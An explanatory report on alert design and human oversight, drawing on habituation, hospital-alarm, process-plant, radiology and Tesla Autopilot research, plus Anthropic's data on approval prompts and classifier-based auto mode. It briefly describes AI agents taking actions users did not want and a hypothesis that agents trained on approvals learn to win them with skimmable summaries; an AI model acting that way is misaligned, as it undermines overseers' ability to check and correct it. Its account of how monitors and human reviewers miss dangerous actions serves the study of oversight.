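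People's eyes paused on an image an average of 9.1 times on the first day and 7.35 times on the fifth, a drop of 19%. Within a day, people made about 0.31 fewer pauses with each repeat of an unchanging warning and 0.20 fewer with each repeat of a changing one, so changing the warning slowed the decline by about a third.

In *What Do We Really Know about How Habituation to Warnings Occurs*, Vance, Kirwan and colleagues (2017) conclude from a five-day experiment that single-session studies are a reasonable guide to habituation over longer periods. Overnight, people regained about 0.37 pauses, roughly half of what they had lost over the previous day's four viewings. Recovery was no greater for changing warnings, and the brain scans showed no significant recovery on the fifth day.

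People need less time to recognise a familiar warning, so looking at it less does not necessarily mean they handle it worse. The participants in the scanner also had no other work to do and nothing at stake.

### Ignoring warnings in daily life

The second experiment by Vance and colleagues measured how people responded to warnings on their own phones. For three weeks, 102 students downloaded and ranked three apps each weekday from an app store that the researchers had secretly built. Before each download, a warning listed what the app would be allowed to do. The students were told to reject any app that could charge their credit card, delete their photos, record them at any time or sell their browsing data. They knew that they might lose course credit if they reviewed too many such apps.

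The students saw fewer than five warnings a day on average, and about 37% of these listed a forbidden permission. At the start, they rejected 87% of the risky apps. After three weeks, students whose warnings always looked the same rejected only 55%, while those whose warnings kept changing rejected 76%. A person can therefore stop heeding a warning after about 70 exposures, even when these are spread over three weeks.

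Rest seemed to help here too. A student's odds of rejecting a risky app were about 2.2 times as high after a break of a day or more. But the researchers used a one-sided test, and the result falls just short of significance on the more usual two-sided test.

Habituation probably doesn't explain the whole decline. Most of the warnings listed only harmless permissions, and students who accepted a risky app came to no harm, so they may have learned that the warnings didn't matter, which is closer to distrust than to habituation. Rejecting an app also meant finding another one. But these factors affected both groups, and the researchers assigned students to the groups at random, so the gap of 21 percentage points is good evidence that the changing design helped.

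It is less clear why varying the warning helped. Half of the 16 changing designs were animated, so they may have worked because they were more salient than the plain warning, not because they varied. A fair test would compare them with a warning that was always animated in the same way.

Changing an alert's appearance could also make it harder to understand. If red means "waiting for a decision" on Monday and blue means it on Tuesday, the analyst can no longer sort alerts by colour. A designer could keep the colour and wording fixed and vary only the layout or border, although the experiments did not test this. Varying the appearance also does not help an analyst who has twelve notices waiting.

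### A month of alarms in intensive care

Hospitals provide the most detailed counts of alarms. For *Insights into the Problem of Alarm Fatigue with Physiologic Monitor Devices* (2014), Drew, Harris and colleagues recorded every alarm from the patient monitors in five intensive care units in San Francisco for 31 days. The monitors produced 2,558,760 alarms for 461 patients. Most were silent text messages, but 381,560 were audible, which is 187 per occupied bed per day, or about one every eight minutes.

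Four nurse scientists then judged 12,671 alarms of six types that report dangerous heart rhythms. They compared the heart's electrical signal from seven angles with blood pressure, oxygen readings and medical records. In a sample that two of them judged separately, they agreed 95% of the time. Overall, 88.8% of the alarms were false:

| Alarm | What it reports | Number | False |
|---|---|---|---|
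| Ventricular fibrillation | Heart quivering instead of pumping | 158 | 32% |
| Asystole | No heartbeat | 792 | 67% |
| Ventricular tachycardia | Fast rhythm from the lower chambers | 3,861 | 87% |
| Pause | Three seconds without a beat | 2,239 | 88% |
| Accelerated ventricular rhythm | Moderate rhythm from the lower chambers | 4,361 | 95% |
| Ventricular bradycardia | Slow rhythm from the lower chambers | 1,260 | 97% |

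One patient produced 5,725 of these alarms, 45% of the total, because the monitor could not detect the weak signal from some of the electrodes. But this patient does not explain the high overall rate of false alarms, because even if all of those alarms were false, about 80% of the other patients' alarms were false too.

True alarms were often of little use. Only 12 of the 168 true alarms for ventricular tachycardia were for episodes that lasted the 30 seconds at which guidelines recommend treatment. These counts exclude one patient whose implanted device corrected the rhythm by itself. *Employing Eye Trackers to Reduce Nuisance Alarms* distinguishes false alarms from nuisance alarms, which annoy people because they are raised without regard to the situation. A better sensor would reduce false alarms but not nuisance alarms.

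Other counts differ widely because researchers count different things. Bridi, Louro and da Silva (2014), in *Clinical Alarms in intensive care*, recorded 426 alarms, including those from pumps and ventilators, in 40 hours in a Brazilian coronary care unit. According to *Impact of Alarm Fatigue on the Work of Nurses*, a 2020 review, responding to alarms takes 35% of an intensive care nurse's working time.

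Drew and colleagues counted the alarms nurses face but did not measure how nurses responded, so their study cannot show how much the alarms harm nurses' attention. Bonafide, Lin and colleagues (2015) filmed 36 nurses at work in a children's hospital to study their responses. The nurses took longer to respond when more alarms needing no action had sounded in the previous two hours. Distrust, habituation and overload could each explain this equally well, because nurses who hear many alarms may also have sicker patients and more to do.

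### Alarm floods in process plants

In a refinery or chemical plant, one fault can trigger hundreds of alarms. If a pump stops, the flow through it falls, the tank behind it fills, the equipment ahead of it overheats, and each change sets off its own alarm. Engineers call this an alarm flood. Before an explosion at the Texaco refinery in Milford Haven, Wales, in 1994, two operators received 275 alarms in less than 11 minutes, or about one every two seconds.

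After that accident, the industry published limits on how many alarms one operator should receive. The best known are in EEMUA 191, a British industry guide, and ISA-18.2, an American standard. The last column below shows how much of each ten minutes the alerts would fill if an overseer needed 50 seconds to judge each one, as the analyst does:

| Alarms per operator in ten minutes | Published rating | Time needed at 50 s each |
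|---|---|---|
| About 1 | Very likely to be acceptable | 8% |
| About 2 | Most that is manageable over long periods | 17% |
| More than 10 | Alarm flood | Over 83% |
| 20 to 100, after a major fault | Hard to cope with | 167% or more |

These limits rest on operators' reports and engineers' judgement more than on controlled experiments. EEMUA's guide drew on a survey of British plants that Bransby and Jenkinson carried out for the country's safety regulator in 1998. The limits also count all alarms equally, although an operator may respond to one by closing a valve in seconds and spend ten minutes diagnosing the fault behind another. The limits work best as a rough sign of trouble, and a designer should measure how long operators take to judge a typical alert.

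Alarm rates in intensive care exceed these limits. Drew and colleagues recorded about 1.3 audible alarms per bed every ten minutes, so a nurse with two patients would hear 2.6, not counting those from neighbouring beds. Computer security teams received an average of 4,484 alerts a day and could not deal with 67% of them, according to a security company's survey cited by Conklin, Gao and North (2026) in *Platform Environment and Cognitive Load as a Cognitive Vulnerability*.

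An average within the limits can still hide overload. The detector in the earlier example raised 105 alerts a day, which is about 2.2 every ten minutes over an eight-hour day. Each takes 50 seconds to judge and expires after 60. If a second alert arrives less than 40 seconds after the first, the analyst can't finish both in time. When alerts arrive at random at an average rate of *r* per second, the chance that another comes within *t* seconds is

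1 − e^(−*rt*)

Here *r* is 105 ÷ 28,800 and *t* is 40, so about 14% of alerts would expire while the analyst was judging the previous one, even if the analyst did nothing else all day. Real faults tend to cluster because agents share databases and instructions, so the true figure would probably be higher.

### Alerts that arrive close together

Alerts can also interfere with one another before the overseer starts to assess them. In laboratory tests, people often fail to identify the second of two targets if it appears less than about half a second after the first. Psychologists call this the attentional blink.

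Wan and Sarter (2024), in *Attention Limitations in the Detection and Identification of Alarms in Close Temporal Proximity*, studied how people who are busy with other work respond to alarms that occur close together. Participants ran a simulated delivery service with eight drones and responded to visual and auditory alarms. The researchers varied the number of alarms and the time between them. Participants had trouble detecting and identifying alarms that occurred at the same time as others, or shortly before or after them. They had more trouble as the number of alarms increased, and the most trouble when the alarms were simultaneous.

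Alarms interfered with each other over longer gaps than basic laboratory research had suggested, so half a second between alerts is not a safe minimum. Visual and auditory alarms also interfered with each other. If two agents need the analyst at once, a chime for one and a flash for the other may not make both noticeable.

Repeated alarms cause a related confusion. *Responding to clinical alarms in unfolding simulated clinical scenarios* reports that many hospital devices use the same general tone and repeat it after about a minute. A clinician who hears a second alarm has to work out whether it signals the same problem or a new one. Giving each problem its own sound would help if there are few enough sounds to tell apart. The analyst's interface could also show a count of open alerts that rises only when a new problem occurs.

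### Removing and delaying alerts

Removing a type of alert that never needs a response may reduce the total only slightly. The hospital studied by Drew and colleagues silenced its alarm for accelerated ventricular rhythm because guidelines recommend no treatment for it and none of the month's 4,361 such alarms coincided with an emergency call for a cardiac or respiratory arrest. The change would remove more than 4,000 audible alarms a month, about 1% of the total.

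Adjusting the alarms for individual patients could reduce alarms further. One patient had a lasting irregular heartbeat and an average heart rate just above the alarm limit of 130. These two conditions set off 30,729 alarms in six days, about 8% of all the audible alarms in the five units that month. A nurse could have stopped most of them by raising the limit to 150 and silencing the alarm for the irregular heartbeat, which was already known.

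A changed setting may stay in place after the reason for it has gone. Drew and colleagues propose that the monitor suggest a new limit when an alarm keeps repeating, and suggest restoring the old one when the patient improves. An interface for AI agents could do the same when the analyst keeps approving one kind of deletion, but if an agent kept making the same mistake, the interface would then suggest silencing the alert about it.

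Delaying an alarm prevents it from sounding for problems that end by themselves. Of the 168 true alarms for ventricular tachycardia, 143 (85%) lasted less than ten seconds. A ten-second delay would have removed these and kept all 12 of the episodes that lasted 30 seconds or more. But all 12 were life-threatening, so a 30-second delay would have delayed help for those patients by half a minute. Drew and colleagues also cite Welch's estimate that lengthening the delay on low-oxygen alarms from 5 to 15 seconds could reduce their number by 70%. Welch calculated this from old recordings and did not study the effect on patients.

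Delaying an alert suits conditions that may correct themselves, such as an agent briefly losing its connection. A deletion with a fixed deadline doesn't correct itself, and a ten-second delay would use up all the time the analyst can spare before judging it.

Hospitals that have tried such changes report large reductions in alarms. Whalen and colleagues (2014) cut audible heart alarms on a Boston ward by 89%, mainly by changing alarm limits and levels. They compared the ward before and after, with no control group. They also gave accelerated ventricular rhythm the highest alarm level so that nurses would look at it, the opposite of the choice in San Francisco.

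There is much less evidence that patients benefit. Paine, Bonafide and colleagues (2016) reviewed the research on reducing monitor alarms and called wider limits, delays and frequent electrode changes promising but unproven. Many of the studies had a high risk of bias, and most introduced several changes at once. In a later randomised trial, Bonafide, Localio and colleagues (2018) had staff at daily safety meetings discuss patients with many alarms. Alarms fell for the patients they discussed but not for the units as a whole, because staff discussed too few patients. Hospitals can therefore reasonably expect fewer alarms from these measures, but cannot yet claim that they save lives.

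### Grouping alerts and holding them back

When one fault sets off many alerts, the software can group them under their common cause. If all three of the analyst's agents lose access to the same database, one notice could replace three. Process plants do something similar when they silence the low-flow alarm on a pump that an operator has switched off. Grouping reduces overload and interference between alerts, but it can hide a separate fault that happens at the same time. The analyst might see "database unavailable" and never learn that one agent had started deleting records from a backup copy. Any alert with its own deadline should therefore stay outside the group.

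Software can also hold back minor alerts while the overseer is busy. Conklin and colleagues propose this for sailors who monitor a submarine's computer network while doing other work. Their system would estimate the crew's workload from data the submarine already records, such as its depth and the number of vessels nearby. When the workload was high, it would show only the more important alerts. It would estimate the risk of a cyberattack separately and show more alerts when that risk was high, because an attack can be likely even when the crew is busy.

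With this design, sailors could learn to accept whatever the software decides. Conklin and colleagues would therefore record every hidden alert for later inspection and have the sailors regularly review some cases that the software could have handled alone. They have not tested the system, and they call the link between the submarine's situation and the quality of human review a hypothesis.

Klößner, Belo and colleagues (2026), in *Intelligent support for Human Oversight*, trained software to decide which alerts are worth showing. A simulated overseer watched four delivery drones, each with eight indicators. At every step, the software could highlight any of the 32 indicators, and received the score

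score = −(errors in what the overseer believes) − 500 × (number of highlights)

The errors carried larger penalties for important indicators. The penalty for being wrong about whether a rotor was working was 100 points per step, so a one-step highlight was worth its own penalty only if it spared the overseer more than five steps of error. The software learned to highlight important changes and to remove each highlight once the simulated overseer had looked.

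The software also sometimes withheld highlights that would probably have helped. Klößner and colleagues explain that a high penalty per highlight, or a simulated overseer who is unlikely to look, makes the software less likely to show any alert. In the simulation, anyone who looked at an indicator knew its value, which is not true of pilots and mode labels. No real overseer has used the system yet, and the researchers chose the penalty of 500 without measuring how much one more alert reduces a person's attention.

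## Alerts for people who supervise AI systems

Software developers who work with AI coding agents answer requests from them all day. A request for permission to act is called an approval prompt. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, used to show one by default before it ran a command or changed a file, displaying what it was about to do. Anthropic changed this default for most subscribers in August 2026. Unlike the analyst's deletion notice, an approval prompt has no deadline, because the agent does nothing until the user answers.

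### How carefully people read approval prompts

Users accepted 93% of these prompts, according to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (March 2026). By August the figure was 97%, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026).

A high approval rate does not prove that users are careless. If 97 of every 100 commands are harmless, a user who read every one would also approve 97%. Anthropic points out that users reject 39% of the plans Claude Code presents, but this may not show how carefully they review commands. People may reject a plan because they would prefer a different approach, while a single command usually follows from an earlier request. The only way to tell whether users are reading commands or approving them out of habit is to show them a dangerous one and see what they do.

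Anthropic paid a research vendor to run a study in which 1,053 professional testers worked on coding tasks in an environment built for the purpose. The testers knew that the vendor was evaluating them but not which behaviour it was measuring. Partway through each session, one approval prompt displayed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one, though approving it had no effect.

Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused the command. Anthropic also gave the same commands to its classifier, a separate AI model that checks an agent's actions before they run, and the classifier blocked 937 of them (89%). Anthropic reports how often the two disagreed, and the other counts follow from the totals:

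| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 |

Together, the testers and the classifier would have stopped 943 commands, only six more than the classifier alone. The testers refused about 15% of the commands that the classifier blocked but 5% of those it let through. The 5% comes from only six commands, too few to be sure of the difference, but it suggests that hurried reviewers are a poor backup for a classifier because they tend to miss the same commands.

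Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands that came early in a session and about 5% of those that came after 50 or more other prompts, while the classifier's rate stayed the same. Habituation could explain the drop, but each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the two figures come from different people. Those who got through 50 prompts may have been the ones who clicked fastest from the start, and Anthropic does not say whether the vendor randomized when the dangerous command appeared.

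Anthropic has a commercial interest in these results. It published them to justify making the classifier the default, and on the same page it advertises that business customers who use the classifier complete about 25% more code changes. The classifier was built to block dangerous commands like these. Anthropic also doesn't report how many harmless commands the testers and the classifier refused in this test, although a classifier that blocked everything would have scored 100%. The testers were not working on their own projects, so they risked nothing of their own by approving a dangerous command.

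These weaknesses probably can't fully explain a gap of 75 percentage points. The 13.6% figure is much less certain as an estimate of what developers catch in their own work, because they might read more carefully when their own data is at risk, or less carefully when they are absorbed in a problem.

Evidence from real use supports the same conclusion but is weaker. Anthropic examined sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged for review. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for occurred in 6.3% of flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those with the classifier. However, users may have chosen different settings for different kinds of work, and an AI model graded the harm.

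### Why a stronger signal would not help

The testers could not have missed the prompts, because their agent waited until they answered. They failed later, when they had to understand the command and decide whether to allow it. A more salient prompt, with a flashing border or a chime, might have made them answer sooner, but it would not have made them read the command more carefully.

To get better answers, a designer has to change the content or number of the prompts. A command that deletes files looks much like one that lists them, so a prompt with the words "permanently deletes 4,000 customer records" would be quicker to understand. Varying the appearance of warnings helped people reject risky phone apps in Vance and colleagues' experiment, and it might help here too. Anthropic's test used only one form of prompt, so it can't show how much either change would help.

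Many users have already reduced the number of prompts themselves. As of June 2026, almost half of active users of the command-line version had written a rule that let certain commands run without a prompt, and 62% had bypassed permission checks altogether or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands. A quarter of interactive sessions began with the checks bypassed, which removes the useful prompts along with the rest.

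### Agents that keep working

In Anthropic's alternative, auto mode, the classifier makes most of the decisions. Reading files and editing them within the project need no check. For riskier actions, a fast filter flags those that need a closer look, and a slower step then checks them again.

Anthropic measured both steps on 10,000 ordinary actions by its employees' agents and on 52 real actions that had gone beyond what the user wanted:

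| | Ordinary actions flagged | Unwanted actions missed |
|---|---|---|
| Fast filter alone | 8.5% | 6.6% |
| Both steps | 0.4% | 17% |

The second step cut false alarms from about 850 to 40 per 10,000 ordinary actions, but let more unwanted actions through. With only 52 examples, the true miss rate could be well above or below the measured 17%. Anthropic says that auto mode is arguably a step backwards for anyone who carefully reviews every action, and still recommends human review for high-stakes changes to live systems.

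When the classifier missed an unwanted action, it had usually detected the danger but misjudged whether the user had agreed to it. In one example, it treated a request to clean up a proposed code change as permission to overwrite the shared history of the code. Users know what they intended, so their attention is most useful for questions about intent, and designers could put those questions directly in a prompt.

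When an action is blocked, the agent is notified and looks for a safer way to continue. It stops and calls the user only after three blocks in a row or 20 in a session. At a false-alarm rate of 0.4%, it would take about 5,000 ordinary actions to produce 20 false blocks. If each decision were independent, three false blocks in a row would occur about once in 16 million sets of three actions. In practice they are more likely, because a classifier that wrongly blocks one action may well block the agent's next attempt at the same thing. Even so, a call to the user should be far more likely to matter than an ordinary approval prompt.

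An agent can also carry on with an action while it alerts the overseer, as the analyst's agent does. These arrangements differ mainly in what happens if the overseer does nothing:

| Arrangement | If the overseer does not respond | What a stronger signal could improve |
|---|---|---|
| Agent stops and asks | The agent waits | How soon the overseer answers |
| Agent continues and raises an alert | The action takes effect | Whether the overseer notices in time |
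| Classifier blocks the action | The agent tries something else | Nothing, until the agent calls for help |

The research on eccentricity, movement and sound matters most for an agent that keeps working without waiting for an answer, because an unnoticed alert can lead directly to harm. If the analyst's agent asked before deleting the records, the analyst could finish a paragraph and then take five minutes to check. But if it asked before every small change, the analyst would probably soon approve deletions as automatically as the testers approved commands. It makes sense to have the agent stop only before actions that nobody can undo.

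Some findings need neither a stop nor an alert. *An AI-Based Public Health Data Monitoring System* (Joshi, Gormley and colleagues, 2025) describes a group at Carnegie Mellon University that checks up to five million health figures a day for outbreaks and errors. Its early alert system produced tens of thousands of alerts daily. The reviewers gave up on them and followed their intuition instead, for example by checking places they had heard about on the news. When the alerts showed nothing interesting, the reviewers couldn't tell whether it was a quiet day or the thresholds were wrong.

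Joshi and colleagues replaced the alerts with a list that ranks the figures by how unusual they are, so reviewers can start at the top and stop when the entries no longer seem worth their time. They report that reviewers worked 54 times as efficiently as with the earlier methods. However, they tested their own system with a handful of reviewers who had helped design it, and the earlier methods included the manual searching that had replaced the alerts. The list suits only work that can wait, such as checking an agent's doubtful edits at the end of the day.

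### Highlighting that adapts to the overseer

Some researchers hope to avoid unnecessary alerts by tracking what the overseer already knows. The drone-monitoring software by Klößner and colleagues learns when a highlight's benefits outweigh its drawbacks. It tracks the overseer's knowledge with a model of where people look, trained partly on earlier recordings of people monitoring drones. At each step in the simulation, the model picks one indicator for the simulated overseer to look at, and it is more likely to pick a highlighted one.

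In one example, a drone flew into dangerous wind just as a failed rotor started working again. The software highlighted the rotor. The simulated overseer still looked at the wind first, then at the rotor, and the software removed the highlight. It never highlighted the wind because the overseer had already seen it. A fixed rule that highlighted every critical event for five seconds would have highlighted the wind needlessly and might have distracted the overseer from the rotor.

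The researchers' main evidence that the software can beat a fixed rule is this illustrative example. They did not report how often each approach led to missed events, and they tested no real overseers. The simulated overseer never forgets, but a real one who noticed the wind and then took a phone call might need a reminder while the danger lasted. Real overseers would also see critical events far less often than in the training scenario, which packed several into a short time.

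### AI marks on medical images

Highlighting some things can also make people less likely to find the things that aren't highlighted. Radiologists have faced this problem for decades with software that marks possible tumours on a scan. The marks usually don't move, and the radiologist is already looking at the image, so the difficulty is where they look next.

In *When and Why Might a Computer-aided Detection (CAD) System Interfere with Visual Search?* (Trafton Drew, Cunningham and Wolfe, 2012), people without medical training searched noisy images for a faint target. For some of them, software marked 75% of the targets and 10% of the harmless items. These people did better overall, but they missed more of the unmarked targets than people who searched without marks. Eye tracking showed that they also looked at less of the image. In a second experiment, the marks were meant to help people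 identify an item rather than find it. These marks neither improved performance nor caused more misses, although people still searched less of the image.

Marks similarly affect how people look at medical video. Troya, Fitting and colleagues (2022), in *The influence of computer-aided polyp detection systems on reaction time for polyp detection and eye gaze*, showed 21 people colonoscopy recordings with and without AI marks around possible polyps. With the marks, their eyes moved around the picture less, and they mistook normal tissue for polyps more often. The software found polyps in a median of 1.2 seconds, but its early marks hardly sped people up. They responded after 2.9 seconds with the marks and 3.0 without.

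People can also take the absence of a warning as evidence that nothing is wrong. Bernstein, Atalay and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Can incorrect artificial intelligence (AI) results impact radiologists, and if so, what can we do about it?* Six radiologists judged the same 90 chest X-rays four times, once without AI and three times with results that they believed came from an AI system. The researchers made 12 of these results wrong, including four that failed to flag an abnormal X-ray.

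| Condition | Abnormal X-rays missed when the AI was silent |
|---|---|
| No AI | 2.7% |
| AI result only | 33% |
| AI result, with a box around anything suspicious | 20.7% |

The radiologists missed far more when they thought the AI had found nothing. The box reduced the harm, perhaps because it let them check what the system was reacting to. These figures come from only four X-rays, which the radiologists had seen before, so the sizes of the differences are uncertain.

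Warnings about the software's mistakes can help if they are strong enough. In *Framing the fallibility of Computer-Aided Detection aids cancer detection*, Kunar and Watson (2023) found that a mild warning did not change how much people relied on the software's marks, while a stronger one with clearer instructions reduced the errors that wrong marks caused. The participants were not radiologists.

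AI support can still do much more good than harm. The Swedish MASAI trial randomly assigned more than 100,000 women to have their breast scans read in the usual way or with an AI system that scored the scans and marked suspicious areas. Radiologists found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women with the AI and 5.0 without it. Slightly fewer women in the AI group were diagnosed between screenings (1.55 per 1,000 compared with 1.76), a difference that could be due to chance. This suggests that the marks didn't lead radiologists to overlook many other cancers. However, the trial also changed how many radiologists read each scan, so it can't isolate the effect of the marks.

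The same thing could happen when an agent marks the risky lines in a long code change. The developer may check those lines carefully and skim the others. The tool could show the marks only after the developer has looked through the whole change, so that they don't influence the first search. This would take longer, and nobody has shown that it works for code.

### Larger warnings in driver assistance

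Tesla's Autopilot is a test of alerts on a much larger scale. It steers and controls the car's speed, but the driver has to watch the road throughout and take over when necessary. If the driver seems inattentive, the car displays a warning and then escalates it. The warning is a response to the driver's behaviour, unlike a takeover request, so it can appear even when the car has detected no danger on the road.

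The US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) examined 956 crashes reported up to August 2023 and found 467 relevant to its investigation of Autopilot. In 211 of these, the front of the car hit something that an attentive driver would have had time to avoid or hit less hard. NHTSA's *Autopilot System Driver Controls* (2024) concludes that Autopilot's controls and warnings were insufficient for a system that needs constant supervision.

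In December 2023, Tesla recalled all 2,031,220 US cars with Autopilot and changed their software. According to NHTSA's *Information Request ID RQ24009* (2024), in the Model 3 and Model Y only, Tesla enlarged the text of the attention warning and moved it higher on the central screen, closer to the driver's line of sight. Tesla also monitored drivers more strictly just after they switched Autopilot on and when they approached traffic lights or stop signs off the highway. Drivers who repeatedly ignored warnings lost access to Autopilot for a week. Tesla also introduced a simpler way to switch Autopilot on and off, which was meant to reduce confusion about whether it was active.

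By April 2024, NHTSA had found 20 crashes in cars that already had the new software. Nine were frontal collisions like those that had prompted the investigation. When NHTSA engineers tested the old and new software with the cabin camera covered, they found no difference in when the warnings began. In *Recall 23V838 Remedy Effectiveness* (2024), NHTSA opened a new investigation into whether the recall had worked, and noted that drivers had to opt in to part of the remedy and could easily reverse it.

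These findings cast doubt on larger warnings but don't show that they are useless. A count of 20 crashes means little without the distance driven, which NHTSA asked Tesla to supply separately for cars with and without the new software. The camera test measured when warnings started, not how soon drivers noticed them. Tesla also changed several things at once, so even a clear fall in crashes would not show how much the larger text had contributed. Almost all the cars now have the new software, according to NHTSA's *Recall Quarterly Report 23V838* (2026), so few are left without it for comparison.

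Drivers can also learn to respond to a warning without attending to the road. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (2024) followed 14 people who each drove a Tesla with Autopilot for a month, using software from before the recall. As the weeks passed, the warnings escalated less often because drivers learned to nudge the steering wheel in time. But they spent more time looking away or doing other things around each warning. As with the approval prompts, a quick response revealed little about the person's attention.

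A separate investigation concerns alerts that came late or not at all. In October 2024, NHTSA began examining how Tesla's more advanced system, Full Self-Driving, performs in poor visibility. Associated Press' *Tesla faces wider probe of self-driving feature* (2026) reports that regulators were looking at nine crashes in which the software failed to alert drivers quickly in fog and other poor conditions because its cameras hadn't detected the hazards. Tesla said that newer software would have prevented three of them. In July 2026, NHTSA's *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026) asked Tesla for more data on whether the system warns drivers early enough for them to respond.

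The driver in such a case receives no signal, so good signal design cannot help. An AI agent that misunderstands its instructions may likewise detect no problem and alert no one. Alerts should therefore not depend only on the judgement of the system being supervised. A separate check, such as a fixed rule that any deletion of more than 100 records needs approval, would work even when the agent was confident and wrong.

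### The argument that oversight wears down the overseer

In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (August 2026), Margaret Mitchell, Avijit Ghosh and Samir Passi argue that supervising agents weakens the abilities it requires, and they doubt that people can keep doing it well. They build on what the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge called an irony of automation in 1983. The more a machine does, the less practice its operator gets, and the less prepared the operator is for the machine's rare failures.

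In their view, agents make this worse because they produce long records of plans, actions and explanations faster than anyone can read them. Overseers cope by taking shortcuts, such as treating an agent's plan as a reliable account of what it will do. If developers then use people's approvals to train the next agents, those agents may learn to win approval with confident summaries that are easy to skim, which would give overseers even less reason to read closely.

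The paper reviews other research and reports no new experiment. Its claims have very different amounts of support:

| Claim | Main support |
|---|---|
| People accept wrong suggestions from automated systems | Many experiments, mostly outside agent supervision |
| People lose track of a process that a machine runs for them | Experiments with simulated automation |
| Developers stop examining what agents do | Interviews and personal accounts |
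| Regular use of AI erodes the skills needed to oversee it | A few early studies of other work |
| Careless approvals train agents to be harder to oversee | Reasoning from related findings, with no direct test |

Anthropic's test adds experimental support for the third claim, with the reservations above. It does not support the fourth, because a decline within one session may disappear after a night's sleep.

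The evidence of lasting harm is thin. The paper cites a study in which brain recordings showed weaker connections between brain regions in people who wrote essays with an AI model, but writing an essay differs from supervising an agent. Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied a task closer to oversight. At four Polish centres, doctors working without AI detected growths called adenomas in 28.4% of colonoscopies before the centres introduced AI and in 22.4% afterwards. The drop is consistent with lost skill, but the patients or the workload may also have changed between the two periods.

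Mitchell and colleagues consider the objection that people will adapt to overseeing agents, as they learned to judge search results. They reply that a search engine returns pages for a person to evaluate, while an agent acts, and the person has to authorise each step. The difference is real, but nobody has followed overseers of agents for long enough to know whether people can learn the new task with practice and better tools.

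The proposed remedies mostly concern what happens after an overseer has noticed an alert. An interface could ask people to record their own view before they see the agent's recommendation, or group related actions for a single review. Employers could schedule breaks, rotate people between tasks and have them regularly do the work without AI. Experiments support some of these measures. In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) found that people relied less on wrong AI advice when the interface made them think before accepting it. Participants also liked those designs least, so users may switch them off if they can. Other remedies are new proposals, such as checking whether an agent's style becomes easier to skim as its overseer tires.

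The paper also recommends planting known errors to see whether overseers catch them, much as the vendor planted dangerous commands for Anthropic. Employers could use records of missed errors to decide when somebody needs a rest. But they could also use them to monitor and penalise staff, a risk that Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge.

### What the EU AI Act requires

Article 14 of the EU AI Act will require developers to design systems that the Act classes as high-risk, such as those that select job applicants or grade students, so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. The design must include "appropriate human-machine interface tools", and the oversight measures must suit the system's risks, its autonomy and the setting in which people use it.

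The people who oversee the system must be able to understand what it can and cannot do, monitor it for unexpected behaviour, and interpret its output correctly. They must also be able to disregard or reverse its decisions and stop it safely. The Act also calls for them to remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output. For certain systems that identify people from biometric data, at least two qualified people must normally confirm a match before anyone acts on it. Under Article 26, an organisation that uses a high-risk system must assign its oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

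These duties were due to apply from August 2026, but an amendment that took effect in July 2026 postponed them (National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, 2026). They will now apply from 2 December 2027 to systems used for purposes the Act lists, such as recruitment and education, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that already have their own safety rules, such as medical devices.

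Article 14 doesn't specifically require alerts, and it sets no colour, flash rate, sound, miss rate or maximum number for them. A developer could try to comply with a flashing notice, an approval prompt or a screen that somebody watches all day. Mitchell and colleagues object that rules of this kind specify what overseers must be able to do but barely address whether a person can realistically do it at each decision.

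An alert can meet only part of what the law requires. Faas and colleagues draw on research by Sterz and others, who argue that effective overseers need the power to intervene, enough knowledge of the situation, control over their own state (such as not being exhausted) and the motivation to do the job properly. A well-designed alert provides some of the knowledge, but it doesn't give a tired or indifferent overseer a reason to read it.

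The AI-graded tests in their workshops show how much the law leaves open. Grading is on the high-risk list, so a university using such a system would need effective oversight from December 2027. Participants in the workshops wanted a clear account of their responsibilities, insight into how the AI had reached its grades, work that felt worthwhile, and contact with other overseers. An alert on borderline grades might direct them to the tests where their judgement mattered most, but they would still have to find the tests that the AI had graded confidently but wrongly. By contrast, the analyst's agent, which tidies a customer database, would usually fall outside the high-risk list, in which case Article 14 would not apply to its deletion notice.

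## Setting alert levels and testing whether they work

The EU AI Act leaves the look and sound of alerts to developers, but authorities for aircraft, nuclear plants and medical devices have written detailed rules about both. These authorities all rank alerts by urgency, but they disagree about what flashing should mean, when to use speech and what counts as acknowledging an alert.

### How three industries rank alerts

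*14 CFR 25.1322 amendment 131* (2022), a binding rule that the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has applied since 2011, sets three levels of alert for airliners. A warning needs the crew's immediate attention and an immediate response. A caution also needs immediate attention, but the crew can respond later. An advisory needs their attention and may need a response later. The FAA's *Flightcrew Alerting* (2010) gives manufacturers optional advice on how to meet the rule.

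Staff at the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission compare control rooms with the criteria in its *Human-System Interface Design Review Guidelines*, which rank alarms by how soon operators must act and how seriously the fault threatens the plant's safety. The commission does not set a fixed list of levels, and its staff can accept a design that departs from the criteria.

Under the medical alarm standard, IEC 60601-1-8, an alarm's priority is high, medium or low depending on how badly a patient could be hurt and how soon. *Design of a novel multifunction decision support/alerting system for in-patient acute care* lists the time classes: immediate harm, which usually leaves too little time for anyone to correct the problem by hand; prompt harm, which usually leaves enough; and delayed harm, which leaves more.

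| | Airliners | Nuclear control rooms | Medical devices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colour | Red for warnings, amber or yellow for cautions, anything but red or green for advisories | One meaning for each colour | Red for high priority, yellow for medium, cyan or yellow for low |
| Flashing | Optional | Until an operator acknowledges the alarm | 1.4 to 2.8 times a second for high priority, 0.4 to 0.8 for medium, steady for low |
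| Sound | Usual for warnings and cautions, which must reach two senses | For every new alarm, except minor ones when there are many | Depends on priority, with sounds that suggest the problem |
| Acknowledgement | Silences the signal, unless it has to continue | Possible only where the operator can read the message | Staff can silence the sound for a time |

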